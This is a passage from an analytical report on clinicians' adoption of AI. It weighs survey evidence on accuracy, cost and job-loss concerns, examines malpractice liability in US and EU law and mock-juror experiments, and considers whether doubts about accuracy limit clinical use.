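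Real surveys show a similar gap. In the Doximity survey, 71% of respondents chose accuracy, but they could select every answer that applied. Sezgin and colleagues asked for the one factor that had most limited respondents' use of AI in the past 30 days. Accuracy came first with only 14.9% (78 people), while 77 people chose lack of access at work and 12.0% chose lack of training. The question format can't explain the whole difference, because more than half of the respondents in the second survey were nurses. That survey also offered the answer that they had used AI with no major limitation, which 14.7% chose.

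Another answer from the same respondents counts against reading the 14.9% as evidence that accuracy hardly matters. When Sezgin and colleagues asked what would help them use AI at work, allowing up to two choices, 43.3% chose proof or evidence, while about 30% chose organisational policy and about 30% chose training. Bold and colleagues found a similar split among their physicians, who ranked infrastructure first among the obstacles but ranked demonstrated effectiveness and accuracy first among the things that would influence their use of AI. A missing login may be enough to keep people from using a tool now, even if they would also want better evidence before relying on it.

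Rating questions create a different difficulty, because people who rate each barrier separately can call all of them important. Among the clinicians in the Digital Medicine Society's survey who used AI, 91% rated integration as moderately or very difficult and 86% said the same of insufficient training. Among executives, 87% rated a lack of guidelines as a moderately or very important barrier and 88% said so of resource allocation. The order means little when the figures are so close together and so near the top of the scale. A ranking question, like the one in Wales, makes people choose, but it doesn't measure how far apart the choices are. Someone who ranks accuracy first may find it a serious obstacle or only slightly more of a problem than the next item.

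### The answers on offer

A more basic problem with the two surveys in which fear of job loss came second is that respondents could not choose between accuracy and the other barriers, so neither survey can show that knowledge or job loss matters more than accuracy. The American survey offered nine named barriers, including knowledge, job loss, cost, staff skills and staff resistance, plus "others", but did not name accuracy. In the worldwide survey, Oleribe and colleagues report that respondents identified hallucination, inaccuracy, unreliable results and clinical errors as further barriers "apart from the itemized barriers", so accuracy was evidently missing from that list too.

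Written comments can't make up for leaving accuracy off the list of options. People tick a listed option more readily than they think of a new one and type it in, so a handful of comments about errors could come from a much more widespread concern. Eight of the 77 Americans chose "others". If all eight meant accuracy, it would have tied with cost at 10.4%, but more people might have chosen accuracy if it had been listed, including some who settled for "knowledge of AI".

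Job loss also looks less important on a second list that Oleribe and colleagues gave the American respondents, which covered challenges in patient care and allowed several answers. Lack of human oversight came first, at 58.2%, followed by biased algorithms and overdependence on AI, both at 54.4%. Job displacement was eighth of eleven, at 32.9%, and high cost and accessibility came last, at 21.5%. Accuracy was again not on the list, but people who want a human to oversee AI presumably expect it to make mistakes.

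Some respondents may have been describing other people's fears. The worldwide survey included executives and managers, and "staff resistance to change" describes colleagues. A manager who chose "fear of job loss" may have been reporting what employees seem to worry about. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* combined interviews with a survey of 498 physicians. The doctors did not express fear of being replaced by AI, and some welcomed changes to their role. The major barriers they described were limited familiarity with AI and weak infrastructure.

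Splitting a barrier into two survey answers can also lower its ranking. Wolters Kluwer listed quality and reliability separately from trustworthy source data, although a clinician might see bad data as a reason for bad output. A combined answer would have scored 47% plus the share who chose only source data, and it would have overtaken cost if that share exceeded 8% of the sample. Since 43% chose source data, this would have happened unless at least four in five of them had also chosen quality and reliability.

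The survey by Sezgin and colleagues listed lack of access and prohibition by policy as separate answers, chosen by 77 and 45 people. Because each person chose only one answer, the two groups can be added to give 23.3%, well ahead of accuracy. Adding the people who lacked training brings the total to 35.4%. So although accuracy seems narrowly ahead when the answers are counted separately, the survey could also support the view that organisational obstacles matter more. That reading depends on why employers ban chatbots, since some may do so because they doubt the tools' accuracy.

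The French survey's main reported concerns did not include accuracy as a separate category. Algorithmic bias was the most common, at 48.3%, and 41% of respondents chose an answer that combined transparency with the reliability of sources. Bias is a form of unreliability, but transparency is a separate issue because a poorly explained answer can still be correct. These figures therefore don't show how many respondents doubted that AI gives correct answers.

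### Who took part and who paid

The American survey had too few participants to rank the barriers reliably. Its top two answers, knowledge and job loss, were six people apart (19 against 13). If the two barriers were equally common, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time. Oleribe and colleagues had aimed for 402 participants and describe their findings as hypothesis-generating. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, cost led reliability by about 28 people out of 355, but among the nurses the lead was only about six people (45% against 41%).

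A larger sample reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct for who was invited. Oleribe and colleagues recruited for both surveys through their own professional networks, and they don't know how many people received the link to the worldwide one. Of the respondents to that survey who gave a location, 42.6% lived in Africa, 34.9% in North America, and 5.1% in Asia. Although the answers came from around the world, the percentages can't stand for health professionals in general.

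Wolters Kluwer used online panels and calls its sample nationally representative. Sezgin and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Alati and colleagues reached people through PulseLife, a French digital platform for health workers. People recruited online may be more comfortable with software than their colleagues, so all three surveys could understate how common lack of training is.

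Several sponsors also have something to sell. Wolters Kluwer owns UpToDate, a clinical reference that its report lists among the trusted databases clinicians use to check AI's output. It asked clinicians to rank criteria for choosing a tool. The most popular criterion, ranked first or second by 51%, was that a trusted medical resource had built the tool "rather than a general tech company". That result favors medical publishers like Wolters Kluwer. Price is not among the five criteria it published, even though cost was the top barrier.

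Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the ranking of cost, which is less obviously convenient for a company that sells subscriptions. Doximity, which offers AI-powered clinical reference and search, and epocrates are in similar businesses to Wolters Kluwer, but their surveys put accuracy first. The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the Digital Medicine Society's report, which concludes that health professionals need better systems and training instead of more tools, then directs readers to the society's own courses. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but they don't fully support its conclusion that the barriers are "human" and not technical, because poor workflow integration, the top barrier, is partly a fault of the software.

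### Which comparisons are fair

Two barriers can be compared fairly only if the same people were offered both as answers to the same question. The table gives the published figures for accuracy, cost and job loss.

| Survey | What people answered about | Accuracy | Cost | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Till and colleagues | Their main concerns | 80% | 25% | Not reported |
| Vimalananda and colleagues | Their own apprehensions | 68.8% | Not reported | 38.8% |
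| German general practices | Barriers they agreed with | About 43% | About 38% | Not reported |
| Wolters Kluwer | Barriers in their organisation | 47% | 55% | Not reported |
| Vlad and colleagues | Barriers in rheumatoid arthritis care | 21% | 36% | Not reported |
| Oleribe and colleagues, worldwide | Barriers to adoption | Not on the list | At most 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Oleribe and colleagues, United States | The most important barrier | Not on the list | 10.4% | 16.9% |
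| Sezgin and colleagues | The main limit on their own use | 14.9% | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Percentages from different rows are not directly comparable. For example, Doximity's 71% for accuracy and Wolters Kluwer's 55% for cost do not show that accuracy is the bigger barrier in the United States.

Four surveys allow a comparison between accuracy and cost, and they split evenly. Accuracy was far ahead among the European specialists and slightly ahead in German general practices, while cost was ahead when Wolters Kluwer asked about the organisation. These three results fit the idea that cost matters more to whoever pays for the tool. The Romanian survey fits less well, because cost led accuracy by 15 points even though no question concerned the budget of a particular workplace. That survey pooled professionals with patients, so it is weak evidence about either group, but it is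 a reason not to treat the pattern as settled.

Training and accuracy are harder to separate. Training was 16 points ahead of accuracy in Romania, but accuracy was ahead by 15 people out of 523 in the survey by Sezgin and colleagues. Neither result justifies a general ranking, particularly because some people who ask for training want help recognising errors.

The evidence on job loss is more one-sided. Vimalananda and colleagues had veterans' clinicians rate both accuracy and job loss as worries, and accuracy was 30 points ahead. Job loss ranked high in the two surveys by Oleribe and colleagues and first in the Cameroon survey, but none of the three included accuracy in its list. In the French survey, 32.5% saw AI as a threat to their profession or skills, but this figure came from a separate yes-or-no question with fewer respondents, so it can't be ranked against the 41% who worried about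 transparency and the reliability of sources.

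## The view that the worry is about legal responsibility

According to the third view, clinicians worry about an AI tool's mistakes largely because they expect to be blamed for them. A doctor who says in a survey that accuracy is a concern may be thinking more about a lawsuit than about harm to the patient. If this view is right, laws that settled who pays for AI errors could increase use even if the tools made just as many errors.

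Some clinicians link their concerns about AI to legal responsibility. A GP interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* would be comfortable with AI making a decision only if the technology company accepted liability for mistakes. If the doctor stayed liable, the GP wanted the tool to flag risks and leave the decision to the doctor. Liability therefore affected how much this GP would delegate to the tool more than whether the GP would use it. Three of the 20 professionals interviewed worried about the legal consequences of not following AI advice, while two thought AI could help them in a dispute by documenting the reasons for a decision.

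One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatry, said that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Others worried about their legal position if they disagreed with a tool's recommendation.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which lobbies for US doctors, made the same argument to the government in a document on the White House's AI action plan, writing that liability concerns "create hesitation around adoption". Its members would gain from limits on their liability, so their survey answers are better evidence than the AMA's lobbying.

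### What doctors and governments ask for

In its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. The 1,419 who answered gave clear liability frameworks the highest average ranking.

| Regulatory action | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
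| Post-market surveillance (tracking a tool's performance and harms after it has entered use) | 3.4 |
| More oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
| Rules on insurers' use of AI to decide whether care is necessary | 4.4 |
| Rules on patients' consent to the use of AI | 4.7 |
| Rules on telling patients about the use of AI | 4.8 |

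Liability was the top choice of 31% of the doctors. If they had ranked the actions at random, each action would have had an average rank of 4.0 and about 14% of the first choices, so the preference is real. But doctors who cared most about safety had to divide their first choices between surveillance and two kinds of oversight. The list also contained only things that regulators can do, so the ranking shows that liability is the legal change American doctors most want, but not whether they would prefer it to a tool that makes fewer mistakes.

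Legal uncertainty is also the barrier to AI adoption that European governments report most often. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) summarises a survey by the World Health Organization's European office, which 50 of the region's 53 member states answered. Of these, 86% reported legal uncertainty and 78% reported financial constraints, while only 8% had liability standards for AI in health. The office calls legal uncertainty the "primary barrier", but the percentages imply that at least 32 countries reported both barriers, and they don't show which was bigger in any given country.

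These answers came from governments, not clinicians. Health ministries are well placed to notice gaps in their own laws, but they can't show that those gaps make doctors hesitate. David Novillo Ortiz, a WHO/Europe adviser, said that clinicians "may be reluctant to rely on AI tools" without clear legal standards, but this is a prediction, not a survey result. "Legal uncertainty" could also include privacy law or device approval as well as liability.

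The same survey has some evidence that countries can start using AI before they settle liability. In it, 32 countries were already using AI-assisted diagnostics, but only four countries had liability standards, so at least 28 were using the technology without them.

### Who may be liable when something goes wrong

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the clinician breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. An AI tool's error therefore does not by itself make the doctor liable, and a doctor who followed the tool can still be liable.

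If a doctor prescribes too high a dose on a tool's recommendation, the doctor is probably in breach of duty if a careful doctor would have noticed the error, but has a better defence if the error was hidden. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, gives the AMA's example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which reviews European law, explains that doctors are not liable for a device's technical errors as such. However, the profession has not yet agreed a standard for using AI, so the test is whether the doctor took due care.

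The patient could also sue the developer, but may not succeed. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Suppose an AI tool correctly flags a brain bleed, but the radiologist disagrees and sends the patient home. The tool worked, so the developer has no defect to answer for, and the claim falls on the radiologist and perhaps the hospital. The patient's lawyer can also point to the alert as evidence that the bleed was visible. Laws that make developers pay for faulty products would not help this radiologist. The protection that the AMA called for in November 2026 probably would not help either, because it covers doctors who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient.

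A clinician who uses a tool that the employer has not approved owes the patient the same reasonable care but has a weaker defence, because the hospital didn't choose or test the tool and can argue that the clinician broke its rules. The hospital may still have to compensate the patient, because employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence, but it can discipline the clinician. Typing a patient's details into a personal account may also break privacy law, even if the tool's answer is correct. In the AMA survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools it provided. Many clinicians may be using unapproved tools, given how many of those surveyed by Sezgin and colleagues used personal accounts.

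Avoiding AI may also carry legal risk. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most careful radiologists used it to check for bleeds, one who refused might have to justify the refusal in court, and fear of liability would then be a reason to adopt the tool.

### American and European law

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who says that in most US states the health care provider is liable if a patient comes to harm when a clinician uses an AI tool. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This is evidence that liability is a barrier for organisations, whatever individual doctors think.

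Liability arrangements show signs of changing. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance. The AMA published a framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine who pays for a claim, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

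In the European Union, negligence claims against clinicians still fall under each country's own law, because the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have harmonised such claims for AI. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a revised Product Liability Directive that makes developers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Under strict liability, the patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link unless the developer disproves it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is not yet clear how courts will apply it to clinical AI.

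The directive does not bind the United Kingdom. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable when a clinician makes the final decision, much as in the Alabama case. A patient harmed by a faulty tool may therefore soon have an easier claim against the developer in the EU than in Britain or most of the United States. Clinicians in all three places still have a personal duty of care.

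Clear rules can reassure only the clinicians who know about them. *Augmenting, Not Replacing (2025)* surveyed 193 Italian clinicians and medical physicists and found that about half were unfamiliar with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The sample was not representative, but most respondents worked in imaging, where people are more likely than most to encounter AI at work.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

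American courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality that proved fatal in the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions with no AI, AI that had also missed the problem, or AI that had found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

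| Version of the brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Jurors were about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed than when there was no AI, even though the radiologist made the same mistake each time. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, which would explain why telling jurors about its errors helped the radiologist.

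These results create a problem for the idea that better accuracy would be enough to reassure doctors. Consider only the bleeds that a radiologist misses despite having AI. If the tool missed them too, the radiologist would lose about 50% of the lawsuits, and if it had flagged them all, about 73%. The average passes the 56% for a radiologist without AI once the tool has flagged about a quarter of these missed bleeds:

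(56 − 50) ÷ (72.9 − 50) ≈ 26%

A better tool should prevent many missed findings, so the total number of lawsuits could fall. But a radiologist who wrongly overrides a good tool may be in more legal trouble than one who had no tool.

Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often doctors are right to override AI. In the earlier Hospital B example, where the disease was rare, a doctor who dismissed all 108 alarms would be right 99 times and wrong nine times, but only the nine mistakes could lead to a malpractice case. Following up every alarm would avoid those cases but subject 99 people to unnecessary tests. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves.

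The way a doctor uses the tool also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a second experiment with the brain-bleed case, in which 282 people read that AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. However, the second reading reduces the time that AI saves.

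Legal scholars had raised a different worry about treatment advice, arguing that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would be more exposed to lawsuits because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this claim on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

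Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
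|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. They considered accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally reasonable, so the experiment did not confirm the scholars' fear.

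A doctor who rejects the standard dose gives a non-standard one, so part of the lower rating may be a penalty for unusual treatment. Comparing patients who got the same dose removes that effect. The Americans rated either dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it (5.45 against 5.03 for the standard dose, and 5.16 against 4.74 for the non-standard dose). The German averages differed in the same direction, although the German public's difference for the non-standard dose was only 0.07.

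Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using AI. Their evidence comes from one cancer case and a tool that the hospital had already adopted, so it does not show whether the law discourages hospitals from buying AI. It also concerns how people judge doctors, while doctors act on how they expect to be judged, so those who wrongly believe that juries punish them for following AI may still hesitate. Together, the experiments suggest that doctors have more reason to fear a lawsuit for overriding AI than for following it. In a hospital that already has the tool, that fear would encourage doctors to follow its recommendations.

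### Why clear rules might not be enough

The main objection to this view is that liability rules only change who pays for an error. A patient with brain damage from a missed bleed is no better off medically if the developer pays instead of the radiologist, so doctors still have reason to want proof of safety. In the AMA survey, 88% considered it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Coverage by standard malpractice insurance was also among their top requirements, so many evidently want both proof of safety and protection from liability.

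Other surveys suggest that worries about accuracy and legal responsibility are partly separate. In the Doximity survey, the share of doctors who selected accuracy as a concern was 23 percentage points higher than the share who selected legal and regulatory uncertainty, so at least 23% selected accuracy but not the legal concern.

Patients harmed by negligence in the veterans' health system generally have to sue the federal government instead of the clinician. Yet the clinicians Vimalananda and colleagues surveyed in that system were at least as worried about liability as about accuracy. Some may not know about the protection. Others may fear an investigation, damage to their reputation or guilt, which they could still face if somebody else paid the compensation.

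Changing who is liable for errors could also change how many occur. If liability moved from doctors to developers, developers would have a reason to prevent mistakes or to stop selling tools for risky uses, and doctors might check the output less carefully. A rise in use after such a reform would therefore not prove that liability was the only obstacle, unless researchers had also tracked the tools' error rates.

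### Telling fear of blame from fear of harm

A survey experiment could separate fear of blame from fear of harm by randomly varying the error rate and liability in descriptions of the same tool. Half the clinicians would read that it makes a serious error in 2% of cases, and the other half would read 10%. Within each group, half would read that the doctor is liable and half that the developer is. If willingness to use the tool depended mainly on who was liable, fear of blame would be the better explanation. If it depended mainly on the error rate and stayed low at 10% even when the developer was liable, fear of harm would be the better explanation. The mock-jury experiments can't answer this because participants judged a doctor's decision, not whether they would use the tool themselves.

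A change in the law would be a more realistic test. If Utah adopted shared liability, researchers could compare use of the same version of a tool there and in a neighbouring state, before and after the change. If use rose only in Utah and error rates did not change, that would support the view that liability holds back use. The researchers would need to count only clinicians who already had access to the tool. Otherwise, the rise might come from hospital lawyers lifting a ban, which would show that organisations feared liability but not that clinicians did. The new EU directive is a weaker test of clinicians' fears, because it makes developers easier to sue without removing clinicians' liability.

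## The view that doubts about accuracy do not stop use

Clinicians' use of AI has grown quickly, according to surveys in which most respondents also say they doubt its accuracy. On the fourth view, these doubts are sincere but do not keep clinicians from using the tools. Defenders of the accuracy explanation can reply that doubt affects which tasks clinicians give to AI, even if it rarely makes them refuse it altogether.

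### How fast use has grown

In the American Medical Association surveys, the share of US doctors who used AI for at least one purpose in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in early 2026. The average number of uses per doctor rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026.

The association's publicity uses a higher figure. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* gives a total of 81%, which includes the 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Some of them may use none. Including unsure doctors distorted the previous survey's result even more. In *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (2025), the association reported that 66% of doctors used AI in 2024, a 78% jump in one year. But 18 of those 66 percentage points were unsure doctors, and the 2023 survey hadn't offered "unsure" as an answer. The share of doctors who named an actual use rose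 by only about a quarter, from 38% to 48%, so most of the growth came after 2024.

Even the 72% is not fully comparable with earlier years, because the 2026 survey listed 17 possible uses instead of 15 and counted some partly completed questionnaires. Those changes are unlikely to explain the 24-point rise, especially since other surveys show the same trend. Doximity found that use rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. The share of users who used it daily rose from 64% to 74%, so daily users went from about 30% of all doctors surveyed to about 47%. In the Wolters Kluwer surveys, the share of doctors who never used generative AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share who used it several times a day rose from 10% to 38%.

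Growth has been slower among British general practitioners. About one in five used generative AI in a first national survey, and one in four did in the 2025 repeat, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. In the United States, growth seems to have continued through 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports a survey in which use rose sharply again, including for clinical decisions, although doctors still worried about accuracy.

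Doctors' use of AI can rise without their concerns fading. In the AMA surveys, use rose by 24 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, while the share of doctors who felt more excited than concerned about AI went from 35% to 37%. Another 40% were equally excited and concerned in 2026. The survey question covers every kind of concern, including privacy, so it is only a rough guide to doubts about accuracy. Doximity's survey would have been a better source, but it published one accuracy figure for both waves combined, which doesn't show whether those doubts changed.

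Growth on this scale rules out that most clinicians who doubt AI refuse to use it, but doubt may still have slowed that growth. The surveys also relied on doctors' own reports, and none tracked individuals over time, so they don't show whether the most doubtful doctors were the last to start using AI.

### Why users might doubt AI more than non-users

In the survey of 519 clinicians by epocrates, about seven in ten used AI at work. Lack of trust was a problem for 82% of the whole sample and 89% of active users. The difference between users and non-users must be larger than those seven points, because the 82% includes the users. If exactly 70% of the sample were active users, the share of non-users, *x*, follows from:

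0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × *x* = 82%

This gives about 66% for non-users, 23 points lower than for users. The true figure could be several points higher or lower because epocrates reports the share of users only as a rounded figure.

One likely reason for these doubts is that users have seen the tools fail. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, of whom 56 used generative AI at least weekly to write clinical documents. Of these 56, 36 had come across an error, such as a wrong dose or a missing diagnosis, that could have affected a patient's care if it had gone into the record. They kept using the tools, and may have thought the time saved was worth an occasional mistake or trusted themselves to catch the mistakes that mattered. Regular users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day.

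Non-users also have less reason to call distrust a problem, whatever they think of AI's accuracy, because they don't have to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answers.

The wording may also matter, because "lack of trust" doesn't specify whose trust or in which tool. In an EBSCO survey, *AI healthcare research explores clinical decision support trust and future care*, 80% of clinicians trusted clinical guidance from AI tools made for health care and based on medical evidence. EBSCO sells such a tool, so it has an interest in distinguishing these tools from AI in general. Still, a doctor could honestly tell epocrates that AI has a trust problem and also tell EBSCO that a particular product is trustworthy.

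Other studies don't find more doubt among users. In the Romanian hospital, 73% of regular users and 77% of other staff were concerned about factual errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and regular users trusted the output more. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, surveyed the same clinicians before and after they used the tool. The share open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99%. These clinicians had agreed to take part in an AI trial and almost all were already open to this use, so a more sceptical group might have reacted differently.

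The epocrates survey is therefore good evidence that people use AI while distrusting it, but weak evidence that using it causes the distrust. The survey also cannot support epocrates's statement that clinicians' trust "has eroded", because it was conducted only once.

### Whether doubt limits what clinicians use AI for

Doctors do not use AI equally for everything. The AMA published these figures for the most common uses:

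| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | 26 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% | 7 |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | 16 |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | 10 |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | 4 |
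| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | 5 |

More than twice as many doctors used AI to summarise research (39%) as to assist diagnosis (17%). This may be because doctors avoid using AI for tasks where a mistake could do the most harm. If so, doubts about accuracy are still a barrier to some uses of AI.

The two categories are closer in risk than they sound. A doctor who asks for a summary of the standard of care may be about to prescribe the treatment it recommends, so some of the 39% were probably using AI for decision support. The gap is also smaller in surveys with broader categories. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 54% of doctors used AI to summarise literature or analyse data, and 41% used it for diagnosis support or to check drug interactions. Epocrates found 54% for research and 44% for decision support.

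Differences in access could produce the same pattern even if doctors doubted both kinds of tool equally. Suppose 78% of doctors had access to a tool for summarising research and 34% had access to one for diagnosis, and half of those with access used each tool. Use would then be 39% and 17%, as in the survey. These access figures are invented, but access does differ, since anyone can ask a chatbot about a guideline while software that reads scans usually has to come from the hospital.

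Regulation adds to the difference, because image-reading software needs the FDA's permission and a general chatbot does not. Many doctors also work in specialties that have little use for diagnostic software.

Clinical risk doesn't seem to be the main influence on how soon doctors take up AI. A mistake in a request for an insurer's approval can delay treatment, but it doesn't give the patient a wrong diagnosis, so if risk mattered most, doctors would take up AI for approvals much sooner than for diagnosis. Yet among doctors in the AMA survey who considered each use relevant to their practice, 43% were using AI for insurance approvals or expected to within a year, compared with 45% for assistive diagnosis. Doctors probably lacked a suitable tool for approvals rather than interest in one, since 82% of those in the Doximity survey wanted AI for insurance correspondence.

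Willingness to use AI can far exceed actual use. *Attitudes, Perceptions, and Factors Influencing the Adoption of AI in Health Care* surveyed 2,705 medical staff across China and found that 78% were willing to use medical AI but only 19% did. In a similar Saudi survey, *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, 72% were willing, but only 37% thought their organisation provided adequate resources and support. A review, *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, found eight studies of nurses' actual use of AI. When use was low, the usual reasons were technical limitations, lack of time and poor integration with other systems. Technical limitations might include errors, but lack of time and poor integration are organisational problems.

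Availability does not fully explain the pattern, which persists when researchers ask clinicians what they want instead of what they have. Doximity found that 87% of doctors were interested in AI for literature searches but only 58% in AI for interpreting medical images or test results, partly because the sample included no radiologists or pathologists. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Healthcare*, a survey of 256 doctors and nurses at a hospital in northern India, found that 66% intended to use AI for workflow and administrative tasks and 39% for clinical decisions.

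In the Indian survey, the difference between intended administrative and clinical use came mostly from people who had never used AI. Among them, 66% intended to use it for administration and 32% for clinical decisions. Among the 66 people who had used AI, the figures were 67% and 59%. Experience may have made them more comfortable with clinical uses, or people who were already comfortable may have been the first to try AI.

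In two smaller studies, differences in availability and regulation cannot explain the results. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 57 acute-care clinicians rated their trust in AI for different kinds of patients. Three-quarters trusted it for stable ward patients, 47% for deteriorating ward patients, and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. The same clinicians rated all three groups, so the higher stakes are the most plausible reason for the drop.

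The second study, *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, questioned 56 clinicians about an AI tool that looks for fractures on X-rays. Of these, 54 felt more confident in the diagnosis when the tool found a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found none. Still, 46 preferred having the tool to working without it. Doubt did not make these clinicians give up the tool, but many gave less weight to its negative results than to its positive ones.

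These two studies are better evidence than the AMA figures that doubt limits AI's role, although both recorded what clinicians said about their trust, not what they did with patients. They also suggest that counting users misses much of the effect of doubt, because a survey would count both a doctor who ignores every all-clear from a tool and a doctor who relies on them as users.

### Whether stated concern predicts use

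Concern about errors is a weak predictor of whether a clinician uses AI. Trust in its output is a stronger predictor, but researchers have not established whether trust leads to use or the reverse.

In the Romanian hospital survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, answers to a yes-or-no question about factual errors did not distinguish regular AI users from other staff. However, fewer regular users than other staff worried about patient confidentiality (30% versus 66%) or legal liability (25% versus 50%). The survey also scored trust in the output's accuracy from 0 to 100, based on five questions. Even regular users averaged only 44 points, but each additional 10 points was associated with 2.4 times the odds of regular use, after adjusting for age, profession, training and other attitudes.

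The two results are compatible. About three-quarters of the staff agreed that errors were a concern, so only the trust score could separate those who were slightly worried from those who were very worried. The headline figures from Doximity and epocrates likewise measure how many clinicians have a concern, not how strong it is. Finding that most users share a concern doesn't prove that the concern is unimportant.

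Research on decision support shows a similar split. Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, combined 17 studies to measure how closely each attitude was related to the intention to use a tool. On their scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Trust scored 0.73, the highest of the attitudes examined, and perceived risk scored only −0.21. A typical question about trust was whether AI could give accurate help with diagnosis, and a typical question about risk was whether the system might malfunction. A clinician can accept that any system might malfunction and still plan to use it.

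Perceived risk mattered more in some individual surveys. It was the strongest negative influence on intention in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, even though average trust was high, and it reduced willingness among nurses in the Chinese survey. Both surveys defined risk broadly, so their results don't separate concerns about accuracy from other risks.

Dingel and colleagues found only three samples, with 478 people in total, that measured both intention to use AI and actual use. The relationship between the two was very strong (0.85). This is consistent with the Chinese survey, where most of the willing staff were not using AI, because more willing people can be more likely to use a tool even when few people have one.

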